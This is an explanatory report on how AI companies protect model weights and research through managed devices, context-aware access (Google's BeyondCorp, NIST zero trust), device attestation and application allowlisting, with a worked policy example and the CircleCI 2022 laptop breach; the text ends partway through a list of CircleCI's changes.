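# Managed devices, context-aware access and application allowlisting at AI companies

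## Why employee laptops matter to an AI company's security

AI companies protect their models, code and internal systems partly by controlling employees' computers, mainly in two ways. First, they let only managed devices connect to internal systems. These are computers and phones enrolled in the company's management system, which lets the company configure, inspect and lock them. Second, they allow those devices to run only approved software, a practice called application allowlisting. Both controls come from ordinary corporate security, but AI companies have an unusual reason to want them, because one of their most valuable assets is a set of files called model weights. These files contain the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

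### From one laptop to the weights

An attack through a laptop could go like this:

1. A researcher opens a compromised file or installs a doctored tool, and malware starts running on the laptop.
2. The malware collects the credentials it finds there: saved passwords, keys, and session tokens, which are the data a browser or program keeps after sign-in so that the user need not sign in again.
3. The attacker uses these to enter company systems as the researcher, and can now read the code, documents and chat that the researcher can read.
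4. Some of that material contains further credentials. The attacker moves from system to system, gaining permissions, until one of them holds the weights or controls access to them.
5. The attacker copies the weights out.

This sequence combines familiar steps and doesn't describe a single incident, though OpenAI did have a laptop compromise in May 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), catalogued 44 techniques for stealing an AI company's research and noted that real campaigns usually chain several of them. Stealing credentials can be the whole attack or one step in a longer one. A thief who only wants research secrets can stop after getting into the company's documents and chat.

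An attacker can use an employee's laptop to steal model weights even if the weights are never stored on it. RAND (2024), an earlier study of how to protect weights, requires them to be stored only on servers at the second of its five security levels. This prevents the most direct attack, stealing a laptop and reading its disk, but attackers can still use stolen credentials because some employees have to work with the weights from their laptops. The server cannot easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker who has the researcher's credentials and controls their laptop. RAND therefore considered dishonest employees and compromised devices together, since measures that limit what a dishonest employee can do with the weights also limit what an outsider can do after taking over an honest employee's device.

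### What an attacker could take

Model weights cost far more to train than to run. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both models are long out of date, but this cost gap makes a copy worth stealing. By RAND's count, the weights of one of the most capable models of the day had leaked permanently at least once by 2024, and arguably twice.

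A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because copying them takes time and creates noticeable network traffic. Most people who use a model inside the company don't need to read the weight files. The company can therefore keep the copies on a few servers, monitor those servers closely, and let staff use the model only through an interface that makes copying the weights hard.

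Algorithmic insights are much harder to keep in one place than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a model architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a model faster. These insights are in code on developers' hard drives, in documents and collaboration tools, in chat, and in people's heads. Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A limit on outbound data might catch terabytes of weights leaving a server, but it would not stop an insight that small from leaking.

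A thief can use a stolen weight file immediately, whereas a stolen training method takes computing power, data and engineers to use but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor that steals such improvements can therefore reach the same performance with less hardware.

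A company can keep weights off laptops altogether, but some spread of insights across employees' machines looks unavoidable, according to the paper, which favors as little spread as possible. It concludes that the company has to harden the devices where insights are likely to be and reduce the number of such devices, and it ranks ordinary problems like compromised devices among the primary threats. Its evidence is the judgment of 20 experts and a literature scan, not a count of thefts. Laptop controls can't prevent what those experts worry about most, which is human intelligence work, meaning bribes, planted job candidates, and researchers who talk too freely at conferences.

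Three other assets matter as well:

- **Source code** contains many of the insights in working form. It can also contain credentials: a figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat from the 2024 study is that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub, the code-hosting service, include unprotected secrets.
- **Signing keys** let a company mark software as genuinely its own. A thief who has one can make malicious software pass as the company's, and any defence that relies on the signature will then let it through.
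- **Customer data** is an asset that AI companies share with most other firms.

### Six ways in, and which of them run through a device

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the defences the company adopted when it released its Claude Opus 4 model, sorts the threats to the company's model weights into six attack vectors. Vectors 1 to 4 are ways of getting in, vector 5 is how an attacker gains wider access once inside, and vector 6 is the theft itself.

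| Attack vector | What it includes | What device controls do about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compromise of employee devices | Malware in files, phishing for credentials, theft of laptops and phones | Address it directly |
| 2. Supply chain attacks | Tampered software libraries and development tools, attacks on cloud providers | Help in part: allowlisting can stop an unknown program that a tampered package installs, but may pass tampered code inside an approved program |
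| 3. Physical attacks | Office break-ins to steal devices or plant surveillance implants, coercion of employees | Help with a stolen laptop, which the company can lock; do nothing about coercion |
| 4. Compromise of cloud infrastructure and services | Attacks on internet-facing servers and programming interfaces, misconfigured cloud resources | Hardly anything: the attacker need not go near a laptop |
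| 5. Privilege escalation | Attackers with limited but legitimate access who expand it | Little: a sensitive system can demand a better-protected device, but the attacker may already be using one |
| 6. Exfiltration of sensitive data | Theft over the network, through compromised devices or through third-party services | Help in part, where the data leaves through an employee's device |

The right-hand column is an inference from how the controls work. Anthropic ties allowlisting only to the first vector, writing that allowlisting and endpoint detection and response (EDR) together block "less sophisticated malware" on company devices. EDR is software that watches a device for signs of attack and lets defenders investigate or isolate it. Anthropic also cited "industry experience" that these controls are particularly effective, but gave no figures. The threat model behind the six vectors covers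 criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and employees without access to the weights. It excludes nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders, so even the direct coverage in the first row is only against moderately capable attackers.

For the other rows, Anthropic relies on other measures, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone gets access to model weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Both are useful because they still work after an attacker has compromised a laptop.

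### Why being on the office network stopped being enough

The rule that a device must qualify for access replaced an older rule that granted access based on the network. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) describes the older arrangement at Google. Employees in the office, on the right network, could reach internal services directly. Employees elsewhere first had to connect through a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted link that in effect puts a distant computer on the office network. A firewall blocked everyone else.

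This design is weak on the inside. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the reference text on the subject from the US standards institute NIST, compared it to an airport, where passengers who have passed one checkpoint are all trusted near the gates. On a company network, an attacker who gets past the firewall can move from machine to machine with little in the way. Security people call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues named it one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. A researcher's infected laptop makes matters worse because the researcher carries it into the network, so it does not have to get past the firewall.

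The boundary also increasingly failed to match where people and data were. By 2011, Tishbi and colleagues wrote, Google had staff working from homes, hotels and buses, and each VPN connection extended the perimeter. VPNs worked poorly on phones and tablets. Contractors in the office had a trusted position on the network, although they needed only a few of the internal systems. Some of the company's own services had moved outside the firewall, to public clouds and software hosted by other firms. As laptops became more common, employees regularly brought vulnerable or compromised ones inside the perimeter.

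Google also had a more specific reason, a sophisticated attack in 2009 known as Operation Aurora. According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, an outside website about the redesign, Google began rethinking how employees and devices reach internal applications after the attack. The result was BeyondCorp, whose basics took several years to put in place. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, described the plan as removing the privileged internal network and putting the company's applications on the internet. Google protects these applications by checking every request and deciding access based on what it knows about the user and the device. The network someone connects from does not determine which services they can reach.

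BeyondCorp is one version of zero trust, a design in which company systems check each request individually and being on the company network grants no access. The idea is older than Google's project. A group called the Jericho Forum was arguing publicly against relying on the network perimeter in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". The approach is now mainstream. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems built from commercial products with 24 outside collaborators.

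The name "zero trust" is slightly overstated, since every working system trusts something at some point. Rose and colleagues describe the aim as shrinking the zone in which trust is automatic. They are also less strict than Google about when checks happen. They describe a system that grants access for a session and may have checked the user only "sometime recently". A thief with a stolen session token can use it until the system checks the user again.

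Zero trust does not by itself require managed devices. Borchert and colleagues wrote of giving staff and partners access "from any device", and Rose and colleagues warned against trusting a machine merely because the company owns it. Their design does require the company to evaluate a machine's condition before granting it access, and it lets the company treat unmanaged devices differently, up to refusing all their connections. An AI company that accepts only managed devices has chosen the strictest of these options. The rationale is that a company can learn far more about the state of a computer it manages than about someone's home PC.

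### May this device connect, and may this program run?

Everything that device controls do on the attack path comes down to two decisions, made in different places.

A company system, or a gateway in front of it, allows or blocks each device that tries to connect. The usual method is context-aware access, which uses rules based on the device, its condition and the circumstances of the request as well as the user's identity. The device's reported condition, such as its operating system version, disk encryption and security software, is called its device posture. Google gives the example of an application that opens only on company-owned, encrypted devices that meet a minimum operating system version. Google Cloud describes a rule that lets remote staff connect from any network if they use a trusted corporate device with a secure password and current patches.

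Application allowlisting runs on the laptop itself and blocks every program except those that match an approved rule. Most other security software looks for programs known or suspected to be bad and allows the rest. Anthropic calls its version binary allowlisting; a binary is a program in the form that a computer executes directly. Allowlisting can block malware that nobody has seen before, because a new program won't match any existing rule.

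Application allowlisting and context-aware access can stop different attacks. If the attacker tricks the researcher into typing a password on a fake sign-in page, allowlisting has nothing to block because no unapproved program runs. But when the attacker tries the password from another computer, the access rule should refuse the connection because that computer is not a managed device. If the attacker instead gets malware onto the researcher's laptop and works from there, the access rule allows the connection because the laptop is enrolled, encrypted and fully patched, and the right user is signed in. Allowlisting had a chance to stop that attack earlier, when the malware first tried to start.

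Context-aware access and application allowlisting can both work as designed and still fail to stop an attacker whose code runs inside an approved program on a managed laptop. Researchers make this more likely than most employees do, because their work consists largely of running new code, much of it written by strangers.

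## How an access request is decided

Google's BeyondCorp is the best documented system for judging access requests by device as well as by user. Most of the public detail dates from 2014 to 2019, so some parts may run differently today. NIST's reference text gives generic names for the same kinds of parts, which helps in comparing BeyondCorp with other companies' systems.

### One request, from a laptop to a code-review tool

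Ward used the example of an engineer in a coffee shop who opens an internal code-review tool on a company laptop, without a VPN. The tool has a public web address that leads to a gateway in front of it.

1. The browser contacts the gateway, which Google calls the access proxy. The laptop presents a certificate, a digital credential that identifies the device.
2. The gateway doesn't yet know who the user is, so it redirects the browser to the company's sign-in system.
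3. The engineer signs in with a password and a second factor. The sign-in system issues a short-lived token and sends the browser back to the gateway.
4. The access control engine applies the rule for this tool. It checks that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the device is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough level of trust.
5. If all the checks pass, the gateway forwards the request to the tool. If any check fails, the gateway refuses it.

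The engineer signs in once, but the engine repeats its checks on every request. Working from the office changes very little. The office network checks the laptop's certificate and then connects the laptop only to the internet and a few basic services, so the engineer still has to go through the gateway. A device without a valid certificate is assigned to a guest or repair network.

Nobody inspects the laptop during step 4. The engine looks up a trust tier, a level that another part of the system has already assigned to the device and that must meet the level required by the tool. Four parts do the work between them:

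| Part of BeyondCorp | What it receives | What it works out | What it returns | Closest NIST term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device inventory service | Reports from management tools, security scanners, certificate records and asset lists | Which reports concern the same device | One merged record per device | Data sources that feed the policy engine |
| Trust inferer | The merged record | The highest tier the device qualifies for, and which office network it may join | The tier, stored in the inventory | Part of the policy engine, run in advance |
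| Access control engine | The user's identity and groups, the device's record and tier, and the system requested | Whether the request satisfies the rules | Yes or no | Policy engine |
| Gateway | The request, the device certificate and the sign-in token | Which user and device are asking | The forwarded request or a refusal | Policy enforcement point |

The last column is an inference from the two designs, which don't match exactly. Rose and colleagues divide the policy decision point into a policy engine, which decides, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing credentials for the session. BeyondCorp has no separate policy administrator. Its sign-in system issues the tokens, and its gateway controls the connection. NIST's model allows such combinations.

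Google's accounts differ on where the engine is located. Ward put it inside the access proxy, whereas *Design to Deployment at Google* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) described a central service that every gateway queries. A central engine lets the web gateway, the gateway for remote command lines and the office network all apply the same rules.

*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that the engine reads its rules in order and applies the first one that matches. A broad rule placed too early can therefore prevent a narrower one below it from being applied. One section contains company-wide rules, such as one that bars low-tier devices from submitting source code. Another contains rules for particular systems, such as one that lets a certain group of vendors use a certain application. If a system's owner writes no rule, Google's default admits only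 full-time employees on managed devices.

The gateway applies broad company policy and leaves finer decisions, such as whether a user may change a particular record, to the application behind it. Before forwarding a request, the gateway removes the user's credentials so that the application cannot reuse them. It can also add the device's trust level, which lets the application show less detail to a less trusted laptop. The gateway and the application verify each other's identity to prevent an attacker from sending the application a request with a forged trust level.

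### How the inventory builds one record from many

The decision depends on the inventory. By 2016, according to Osborn and colleagues, it drew on more than 15 sources, took in about three million changes a day, and had accumulated billions of changes and over 80 terabytes of data. Software automatically collects some of this, called observed data, such as the operating system version, installed programs, and the result of the last security scan. IT staff enter the rest by hand, including who owns a device and which networks it may join.

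Merging the sources is hard because they identify the same laptop in different ways. The asset list might have an asset number and the laptop's serial number, while the system that keeps disk-encryption keys has the hard drive's serial number. The certificate authority has a certificate fingerprint, and the network equipment has a network card address. These records may look like four separate devices until a program on the laptop reports several of the identifiers together. Repairs complicate the matching again because technicians replace drives and motherboards or move them between machines.

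Google uses the certificate as a device's lasting identifier. A device with a new certificate counts as a new device, even if everything else about it is the same. If the same certificate appears on a second machine, the system detects that the other identifiers don't match and lowers the trust tier.

A device is untrusted until the inventory contains enough information about it to justify a higher tier. The system also re-evaluates a known device if it stops reporting, because otherwise an attacker could keep a laptop in its current tier by switching off its reporting software. Some equipment, such as printers, can't run reporting software, so IT staff assign its access by hand.

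Some sources send changes to the inventory as they happen. Others, mostly third-party products, send them only when the inventory queries them, and more frequent queries put more load on their servers. A change from one of these could take several minutes to register.

**Contradictory records.** The inventory compares data from several sources. Osborn and colleagues gave consistent data from all sources as an example of what a high tier might require, so a healthy device can lose its tier if its records contradict each other.

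That last policy is sensible for security, but it means a clerical mistake can lock an employee out. Osborn and colleagues warned that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could keep hundreds or even thousands of employees from applications they need. Typing errors at delivery were common. Sometimes a single record contained data from two laptops, and somebody had to find the machines and read the numbers off them to separate it. Google tightened its checks on data entry and ran artificial device records through the live system to confirm that they received the expected tier. The cleanup also left more of the company's devices with the latest security patches.

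### How devices and systems get their tiers

The trust inferer compares the merged record with the rules for the device's operating system. In the examples Ladenheim and King (2019) gave in the third part of *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, basic access requires an approved version of the operating system, and the highest tier also requires conditions such as disk encryption and the latest security patches. Fixed properties can matter too. SecurityWeek's *This is How Google Secures Devices for Its 61,000 Employees* (2017) reported that an Android phone under Google's full management could reach more sensitive data than an employee's own phone with a separate work profile.

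Every internal system has a minimum tier that reflects how sensitive its data is. Janosko and La Prairie (2017) wrote in *Mobility best practice in connected workspaces* that reading and writing in the same system can require different tiers. Google wanted each system's owners to choose the tier, because a central team couldn't classify every new service. But an owner who underestimates how sensitive a system is will also give it less protection.

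Google began with four tiers: untrusted, basic access, privileged access and highly privileged access. By 2019 it had dropped the privileged tier, so most devices fell into the other three. Security staff had liked the extra precision. But employees could choose the tier for their own device, accepting more restrictions in return for more access, and they couldn't work out which tier would give them access to all the systems they needed. Ladenheim and King concluded that the extra tier caused "intense confusion without much benefit". Google still adds extra device conditions for its most sensitive systems, which only a small part of the staff uses.

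A device's tier can drop in steps. In Osborn and colleagues' examples, a laptop missing some noncritical patches drops to an intermediate tier and loses access to some applications. One that lacks a critical patch, or whose antivirus software reports an infection, may reach only the services that can repair it. A laptop reported stolen can lose access to everything. Keeping a high tier also demands more of the user, who may have to install an operating system update within a few business days and confirm their presence more often.

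To regain a tier, a device has to meet the rules again and report that it does. The repair services must therefore accept devices that no other service accepts. Google lets any device it owns reach the services that install and patch its operating system. This also lets new machines start from an untrusted network and build up trust as they install security software. *BeyondCorp 5* (2017), a later paper in Google's series, describes automated preparation that makes a new employee's computer trusted by the first login. Google can also give devices a grace period or an exception, which is a recorded permission to depart from a rule.

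### One engineer, three laptops

The rule below is made up but follows Google's pattern. It covers a low-sensitivity internal wiki and a system that holds model weights.

```
tier(device):
    if device is not in the company inventory   -> UNTRUSTED
    if device lacks a critical patch
       or has stopped reporting                 -> UNTRUSTED
    if device is encrypted
       and has every current patch
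       and all records about it agree           -> HIGH
    otherwise                                   -> BASIC

allow(user, device, system):
    user signed in with password and security key
    and user belongs to system.allowed_group
    and tier(device) >= system.minimum_tier

wiki:           allowed_group = staff,         minimum_tier = BASIC
weights system: allowed_group = weights_team,  minimum_tier = HIGH
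```

An engineer on the weights team signs in correctly from three laptops. The managed laptops are encrypted, still reporting and free of conflicting records. One of them is missing a noncritical update but is otherwise fully patched.

| Laptop | Tier | Wiki | Weights system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed, fully patched | HIGH | Allowed | Allowed |
| Managed, missing a noncritical patch | BASIC | Allowed | Refused |
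| Personal | UNTRUSTED | Refused | Refused |

The user, password and security key are the same in all three rows, so only the device affects the decision. If the missing patch were critical, the second laptop would lose access to the wiki too. The personal laptop might be in excellent condition, but the company has no record of that. A company could instead create a tier for personal devices and give that tier access to the wiki.

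Commercial products express such conditions in much the same way. Google's *Control access to apps based on user & device context* gives the condition for a password plus a hardware key as `request.auth.claims.crd_str.pwd == true && request.auth.claims.crd_str.hwk == true`.

The made-up rule requires every condition to be met separately, which Rose and colleagues call a criteria-based approach. The alternative is to add up weighted factors and compare the total score with a threshold. Scores adapt more easily, but depending on the weighting, a strong sign-in could make up for a missing patch. Separate criteria seem the better choice for a system holding model weights, because an administrator can tell exactly which failure will block access.

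### What the engineer does after getting in

The made-up rule also ignores history, so it treats an engineer's first request of the day the same as the five-hundredth. Rose and colleagues call this a singular approach, and they prefer a contextual one that considers the user's recent activity. Their example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the officer's role, so a system can detect the change only if it keeps a record of earlier requests. This record matters most in the first row of the table, where an attacker working through the patched laptop would pass every check.

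Google's proposal *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) argues that AI agents have broken the assumptions behind BeyondCorp: that a person is making the request, at a person's speed, and that an application is the right unit to grant access to. An agent working for an employee may have all of that employee's permissions and use them much faster. The proposed system would decide on each action on each piece of data, whether a person or an agent makes the request.

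In one scenario, an employee asks an AI agent that is authorized to read sales reports to open a confidential planning document. The BeyondCorp check allows it because the employee, agent and machine all have valid credentials. The new system also takes into account that the employee works on financial accounts in one region, has recently tried to open other unrelated material, and has no assignment that calls for this document. It requires the employee to confirm the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document. If the employee can't do this, the system can cut off some or all of their access.

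An access decision needs far more information than a device's tier. Google's proposal gets it from personnel records, project assignments, access logs and AI-generated labels for how sensitive a document is. The AI models do most of their processing before a request arrives, because running them during each request would take too long. Fixed rules set minimum requirements that the AI-based judgments can't relax.

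The idea fits model weights well, since letting a researcher run a model is very different from letting them copy it. But Valente and Zalewski offer only a vision and invented scenarios, and give no figures for how many attacks the system catches or how often it interrupts honest staff. False alarms could be a particular problem in research, where people often have good reasons to read outside their assigned project. The contrast with BeyondCorp is also a little too sharp, since Ward was already describing different rules for viewing and updating the same bug tracker in 2014.

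### How often the gate checks

BeyondCorp checks every request, which works naturally for web pages, where each click sends a new one, but not for long-lived connections. Google's remote desktop tool could not tolerate the delay of running through the gateway, so Cittadini and colleagues had the gateway check the user and device only when a session began. Google also wrapped SSH, the standard way to work on a distant server from a command line, in a web connection that the gateway could check. The paper's description suggests that this check also happens when the connection opens. AI researchers often work on servers through such connections, so an AI company would need some way to close them when a laptop loses its tier. In NIST's model, the policy administrator does this.

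Google's current product for other companies has a similar split. According to Google's *Protect your business with Context-Aware Access*, the service keeps re-evaluating access to Google's own core applications, such as Gmail and Drive. For outside applications that accept a Google sign-in through a standard called SAML, it checks access only at sign-in. If a user signs in at the office and then walks to a coffee shop, the service checks Gmail access again at the new location, but it doesn't recheck access to the SAML application until the session ends and the user signs in again.

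For SAML applications, session length matters as much as the access rule. A company might require disk encryption and current patches but let a sign-in last for weeks, during which the laptop could fall below that standard without losing access.

Google applies context-aware access policies only to users with certain licences, so a user without one gets in as usual, even if an administrator has applied the policy to that user's whole group. This coverage gap would be easy to miss because the policy looks active. The policies also don't restrict service accounts, which are for software rather than people, when they call Google's APIs.

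### How quickly a change takes effect

A gateway that checks every request can still rely on old information. If malware turns off a laptop's disk encryption, the change has to reach the inventory, the system has to assign the laptop a new tier, and the gateway has to receive that update. Osborn and colleagues reported that the last step typically took less than a second at Google. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the system waits for a report on the laptop's state.

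In Google's commercial product, that wait can be long. Endpoint Verification, the program that collects information from laptops, sends a full report every four hours and checks for changes in device posture every hour, according to Google's *Sync device information manually*. A laptop could therefore fail the company's rule for most of an hour before the gate receives data showing the failure. Phones under Google's basic level of management can take a few days to synchronize their operating system version and encryption status. "Continuous" evaluation in this product means Google keeps applying the rule to the latest data it has, which may not be very recent.

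The delay can also lock out honest users, such as an employee who has just installed a missing patch. Google's *Context-Aware Access FAQ* suggests forcing a refresh of the stored device state when a correct rule refuses someone, which users can do by pressing "Sync now" in the laptop program. More frequent automatic reports would improve both security and convenience but would put more load on the devices and servers.

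Some access changes can take effect without waiting for the laptop. When a flaw in plugins shipped with the Chrome browser put employees at risk, Google's security team wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated browser to a page with update instructions. Cittadini and colleagues reported that the rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes. Google also denied access to devices that might have been exposed to Stagefright, an Android vulnerability, without waiting for their next request. To remove a person's access, Google adds them to a special group that one of the first company-wide rules blocks everywhere.

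These changes are possible because a device's identity is separate from its tier. Google's earlier system treated a valid certificate as proof that the device was trustworthy. Ladenheim and King explained that because certificates lasted a year, a new security requirement could take a year to reach every device, and the only quick response to a problem was to revoke the certificate, which cut the device off completely. Now a device's tier can move up or down without a change to its certificate.

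### When the policy service fails

If the access control engine stops responding, the gateway can either let requests through (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). Failing open lets an attacker who can disable the engine get past every rule, while failing closed stops the company from working. Rose and colleagues describe a design that fails closed, in which no connection goes ahead without the policy service's approval. They accept that one operating mistake, such as a cloud provider accidentally taking the service offline, could stop an entire organization from working. They recommend running the service in a well-protected cloud or copying it to several locations, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

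Google's gateway keeps local copies of the data it needs and can continue with the latest copy if a source goes down. This keeps people working, but a laptop reported stolen after the last copy was made might keep its old tier until the source returns. A company could set different rules for different systems, allowing access to the wiki based on data that is a few hours old but blocking access to the model weights as soon as fresh data stops arriving. Losing access to the weights for a few hours would disrupt work, but would probably do less harm than a theft.

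The people who repair the policy service need a way in when it is down. Google built repair paths that bypass the gateway, and it lets a very small group of maintainers restore the inventory by replaying a log of past changes. Any such path would also be useful to an attacker, so it needs strong protection of its own.

A policy service can also keep running but make wrong decisions. Because Google can change every device's tier almost at once, a bug in a trust rule can lock out the whole company just as quickly. Ladenheim and King described how Google uses dashboards covering 30 days to measure how many devices a new rule would affect before enforcing it. They also recommended alarms for when too many devices lose or gain trust at once. A sudden gain is more dangerous because employees complain when they lose access but rarely when they have too much. Cittadini and colleagues found that tests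 caught obvious mistakes but some logic errors still reached the live system, so engineers had to be able to undo a rule quickly.

Wrong decisions can also be deliberate. An administrator who can edit the rules can grant access to any system they protect, and so can an attacker who takes over the administrator's account. Even being able to read the rules helps an attacker, because they show which accounts can reach the weights and are therefore worth attacking. Rose and colleagues recommend that the tool storing the rules have the most restrictive access policy in the company and be accessible only from dedicated administrator accounts.

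## How a device proves that it is managed

The gateway must identify a laptop before it can look up the laptop's trust tier. Companies use a pair of cryptographic keys for this. The laptop signs data with a private key that stays secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A serial number isn't enough, because anyone who learns it can send it from another computer.

### From enrolment to sign-in

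Enrolment usually happens once, when the company sets up the laptop:

1. The management system tells the laptop to create a key pair.
2. The laptop sends the public key to the company's certificate authority, the service that issues certificates, with some evidence that it is entitled to one.
3. The certificate authority checks the evidence and signs a certificate that links the public key to this laptop.
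4. The inventory adds the certificate to the laptop's record.

At sign-in, the laptop and the gateway go through a short exchange:

1. The laptop connects and presents its certificate.
2. The gateway sends a challenge, which is a random value it has not used before.
3. The laptop signs the challenge with its private key.
4. The gateway checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that the company's own certificate authority issued the certificate, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that the company hasn't revoked it.
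5. The gateway finds the laptop in the inventory and reads its trust tier.

The certificate isn't secret, but an attacker who copies it can't sign the challenge. A recording of an earlier sign-in doesn't help either, because the next challenge will be different. The company revokes a certificate when it no longer trusts the key, for example after a theft.

All of this depends on the evidence that the laptop gives at enrolment, which can be weak. Many management systems have used SCEP, a protocol more than 20 years old that was designed for network equipment. According to Smallstep's *ACME Device Attestation Explained*, a device can request a certificate if it has a shared password and is set up to trust the company's certificate authority. An attacker who learns the password could therefore enrol their own computer, and its signatures would be valid. The company might still catch the intruder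 if its inventory has no purchase record for that computer. Smallstep sells a replacement for SCEP, but the weakness follows from how the protocol works.

### Copied keys, hardware keys and attested keys

How much a valid signature proves depends on where the private key is and how the company knows that.

| Where the private key is | What a valid signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
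| In an ordinary file | The connecting computer has a copy of the key | Whether that computer is the enrolled laptop |
| In a security chip, with no attestation | The enrolled laptop made the signature, provided the key really is in its chip | Whether the key is in a chip at all, and which program asked for the signature |
| In a security chip, with the manufacturer's attestation | A genuine, identified device holds the key | Whether malware is running on the device, and who is using it |

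Malware can copy a key stored in an ordinary file. The attacker can then install the key and certificate on another computer and pass the gateway's checks. An inventory like Google's may show that the certificate is on a second machine, but only after the attacker has a working key.

A security chip prevents the device's private key from being copied. On most Windows laptops this chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and on Macs it is the Secure Enclave. The chip creates the key and signs with it, but doesn't release it to the rest of the computer. Apple describes the Secure Enclave's protection against key extraction as very strong, even if an attacker has compromised the main processor. A Mac can use such a key with its management service, office Wi-Fi or the built-in VPN client. Erasing or restoring the Mac destroys the key, so the company has to issue a new one.

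The certificate authority can't tell from the public key whether the private key is stored in a chip or in a file. If malware controls the laptop during enrolment, it can create a key pair in software and submit that public key instead. Attestation addresses this problem. An attestation is a statement about a device, or about where a key is stored, signed by a hardware-protected key.

Apple's version, Managed Device Attestation, works with a certificate protocol called ACME. Smallstep's *Unlocking Zero Trust Security* outlines the exchange. The company's certificate server sends the Mac a challenge, and the Mac asks Apple's attestation servers to verify its identity. If they do, the Mac receives an attestation certificate from Apple, which it passes to the company's server. The server then has three things to check, according to Apple:

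- that Apple's own root authority for enterprise attestation stands behind the certificate
- that the freshness code, a hash of a value from the company's challenge, matches this request, which rules out an old attestation
- that the other properties in the certificate, such as the device's identity, are the expected ones

If the server accepts the attestation, it can issue the Mac a certificate for ordinary use. A stolen enrolment password alone is no longer enough to get that certificate. The company then has strong evidence that the Mac is a specific, genuine Apple device managed by the company's management service.

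The company has to trust Apple for this. In a 2022 conference session, Apple argued that this trust need only cover the Secure Enclave and the attestation servers, which consult manufacturing records and a catalogue of operating systems, rather than all of Apple's code. That is a fair argument for a company whose staff already use Macs.

The benefit also depends on where the company uses the resulting certificate. In one arrangement Apple describes, the Mac uses it only to identify itself to the management service. The service can then reliably identify the Mac it is configuring, but a gateway that still accepts an older, copyable certificate is no more secure. Early adoption of attestation was slow, mainly because the major makers of management software took time to support it, according to *Managed Device Attestation for Apple devices*.

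TPMs can support attestation too. Google Cloud (2022) describes Verified Access, a ChromeOS feature that uses a laptop's TPM to confirm the laptop's identity and check that it started with an unmodified operating system and is subject to the company's policy. A gateway or office Wi-Fi network can require this confirmation before letting the laptop connect, and a certificate authority can require it before issuing a certificate. An administrator has to turn the feature on and install a browser extension on every laptop, so buying laptops with TPMs isn't enough to get attestation.

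### Why a compromised laptop can report that it is healthy

Attestation covers only a few facts about a device. Most device posture data comes from a program on the laptop that queries the operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system can make it return whatever values the access rule requires, so the program can send a false report even when it is working correctly.

A signature from the laptop's hardware key shows which laptop sent the report but not whether the report is true, because the chip signs the data that the operating system gives it. For the same reason, a phone may wrongly report that its built-in restrictions are intact after an attacker has removed them.

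The remedy is to get the evidence from something that the operating system can't alter. Verified boot does this by checking the system's code as the laptop starts. But malware can arrive later and run as an ordinary program without modifying the operating system, so an infected laptop can still correctly pass the startup check.

Such malware may not need to falsify the posture report, because it can steal browser cookies from a laptop whose report is accurate. Posture reports are still useful for finding neglected laptops, which are easier to compromise, but they are much worse at finding laptops that an attacker has already taken over.

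### The employee's security key is a different key

Employees at security-conscious companies often carry a hardware security key, a small device that they plug in or tap when they sign in. Like the laptop's chip, it contains a private key and signs challenges, but it identifies the employee rather than the computer.

Google Cloud calls security keys the strongest second factor it supports. Their main advantage is that they resist phishing. An attacker can trick an employee into typing a six-digit code on a fake sign-in page, then enter the code on the real one. A security key's signature covers the address of the website the browser is visiting, so the real site will reject a signature made for the fake one.

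A security key works on a managed laptop, a home PC or a computer full of malware, and its signature does not show the server which of these it was used on. A laptop can present its device certificate no matter who is at the keyboard, so the certificate does not identify the user. A company that wants to know both who is connecting and from which computer has to check both the security key and the device certificate.

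Both checks can also fail to protect a session if they happen only at sign-in. After sign-in, the browser receives a session token, usually stored in a cookie, which many services accept without checking either key again.

### What CircleCI lost in December 2022

CircleCI, which builds and tests software automatically for other companies, disclosed a breach on January 4, 2023. According to its incident report (CircleCI, 2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022, and the company's antivirus software didn't detect it. The malware stole a valid session for single sign-on, the system that lets an employee sign in once and use many applications, and the attacker used the session from a remote location.

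The engineer had signed in with a second factor, but that didn't help because it protects the sign-in, and the attacker never signed in. The stolen cookie came from a sign-in the engineer had already completed. *Device Bound Session Credentials* (Helme, 2026) points out that a thief who replays a cookie doesn't have to phish anyone or defeat a passkey, so a stolen cookie can be far more useful than a stolen password.

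The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's production systems, so the attacker could get into some of them. The attacker apparently explored these systems on December 19 and copied data out on December 22, including customers' keys and tokens for other services. The data was encrypted, but the attacker also took encryption keys from a running program. CircleCI began investigating on December 29, after a customer reported suspicious activity, and shut off the engineer's access on January 4, 19 days after the infection. When it published the report, fewer than five customers had told it of resulting break-ins to their other systems.

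CircleCI made several changes:

- It set its device-management and antivirus software to detect and block the behaviour of this malware.
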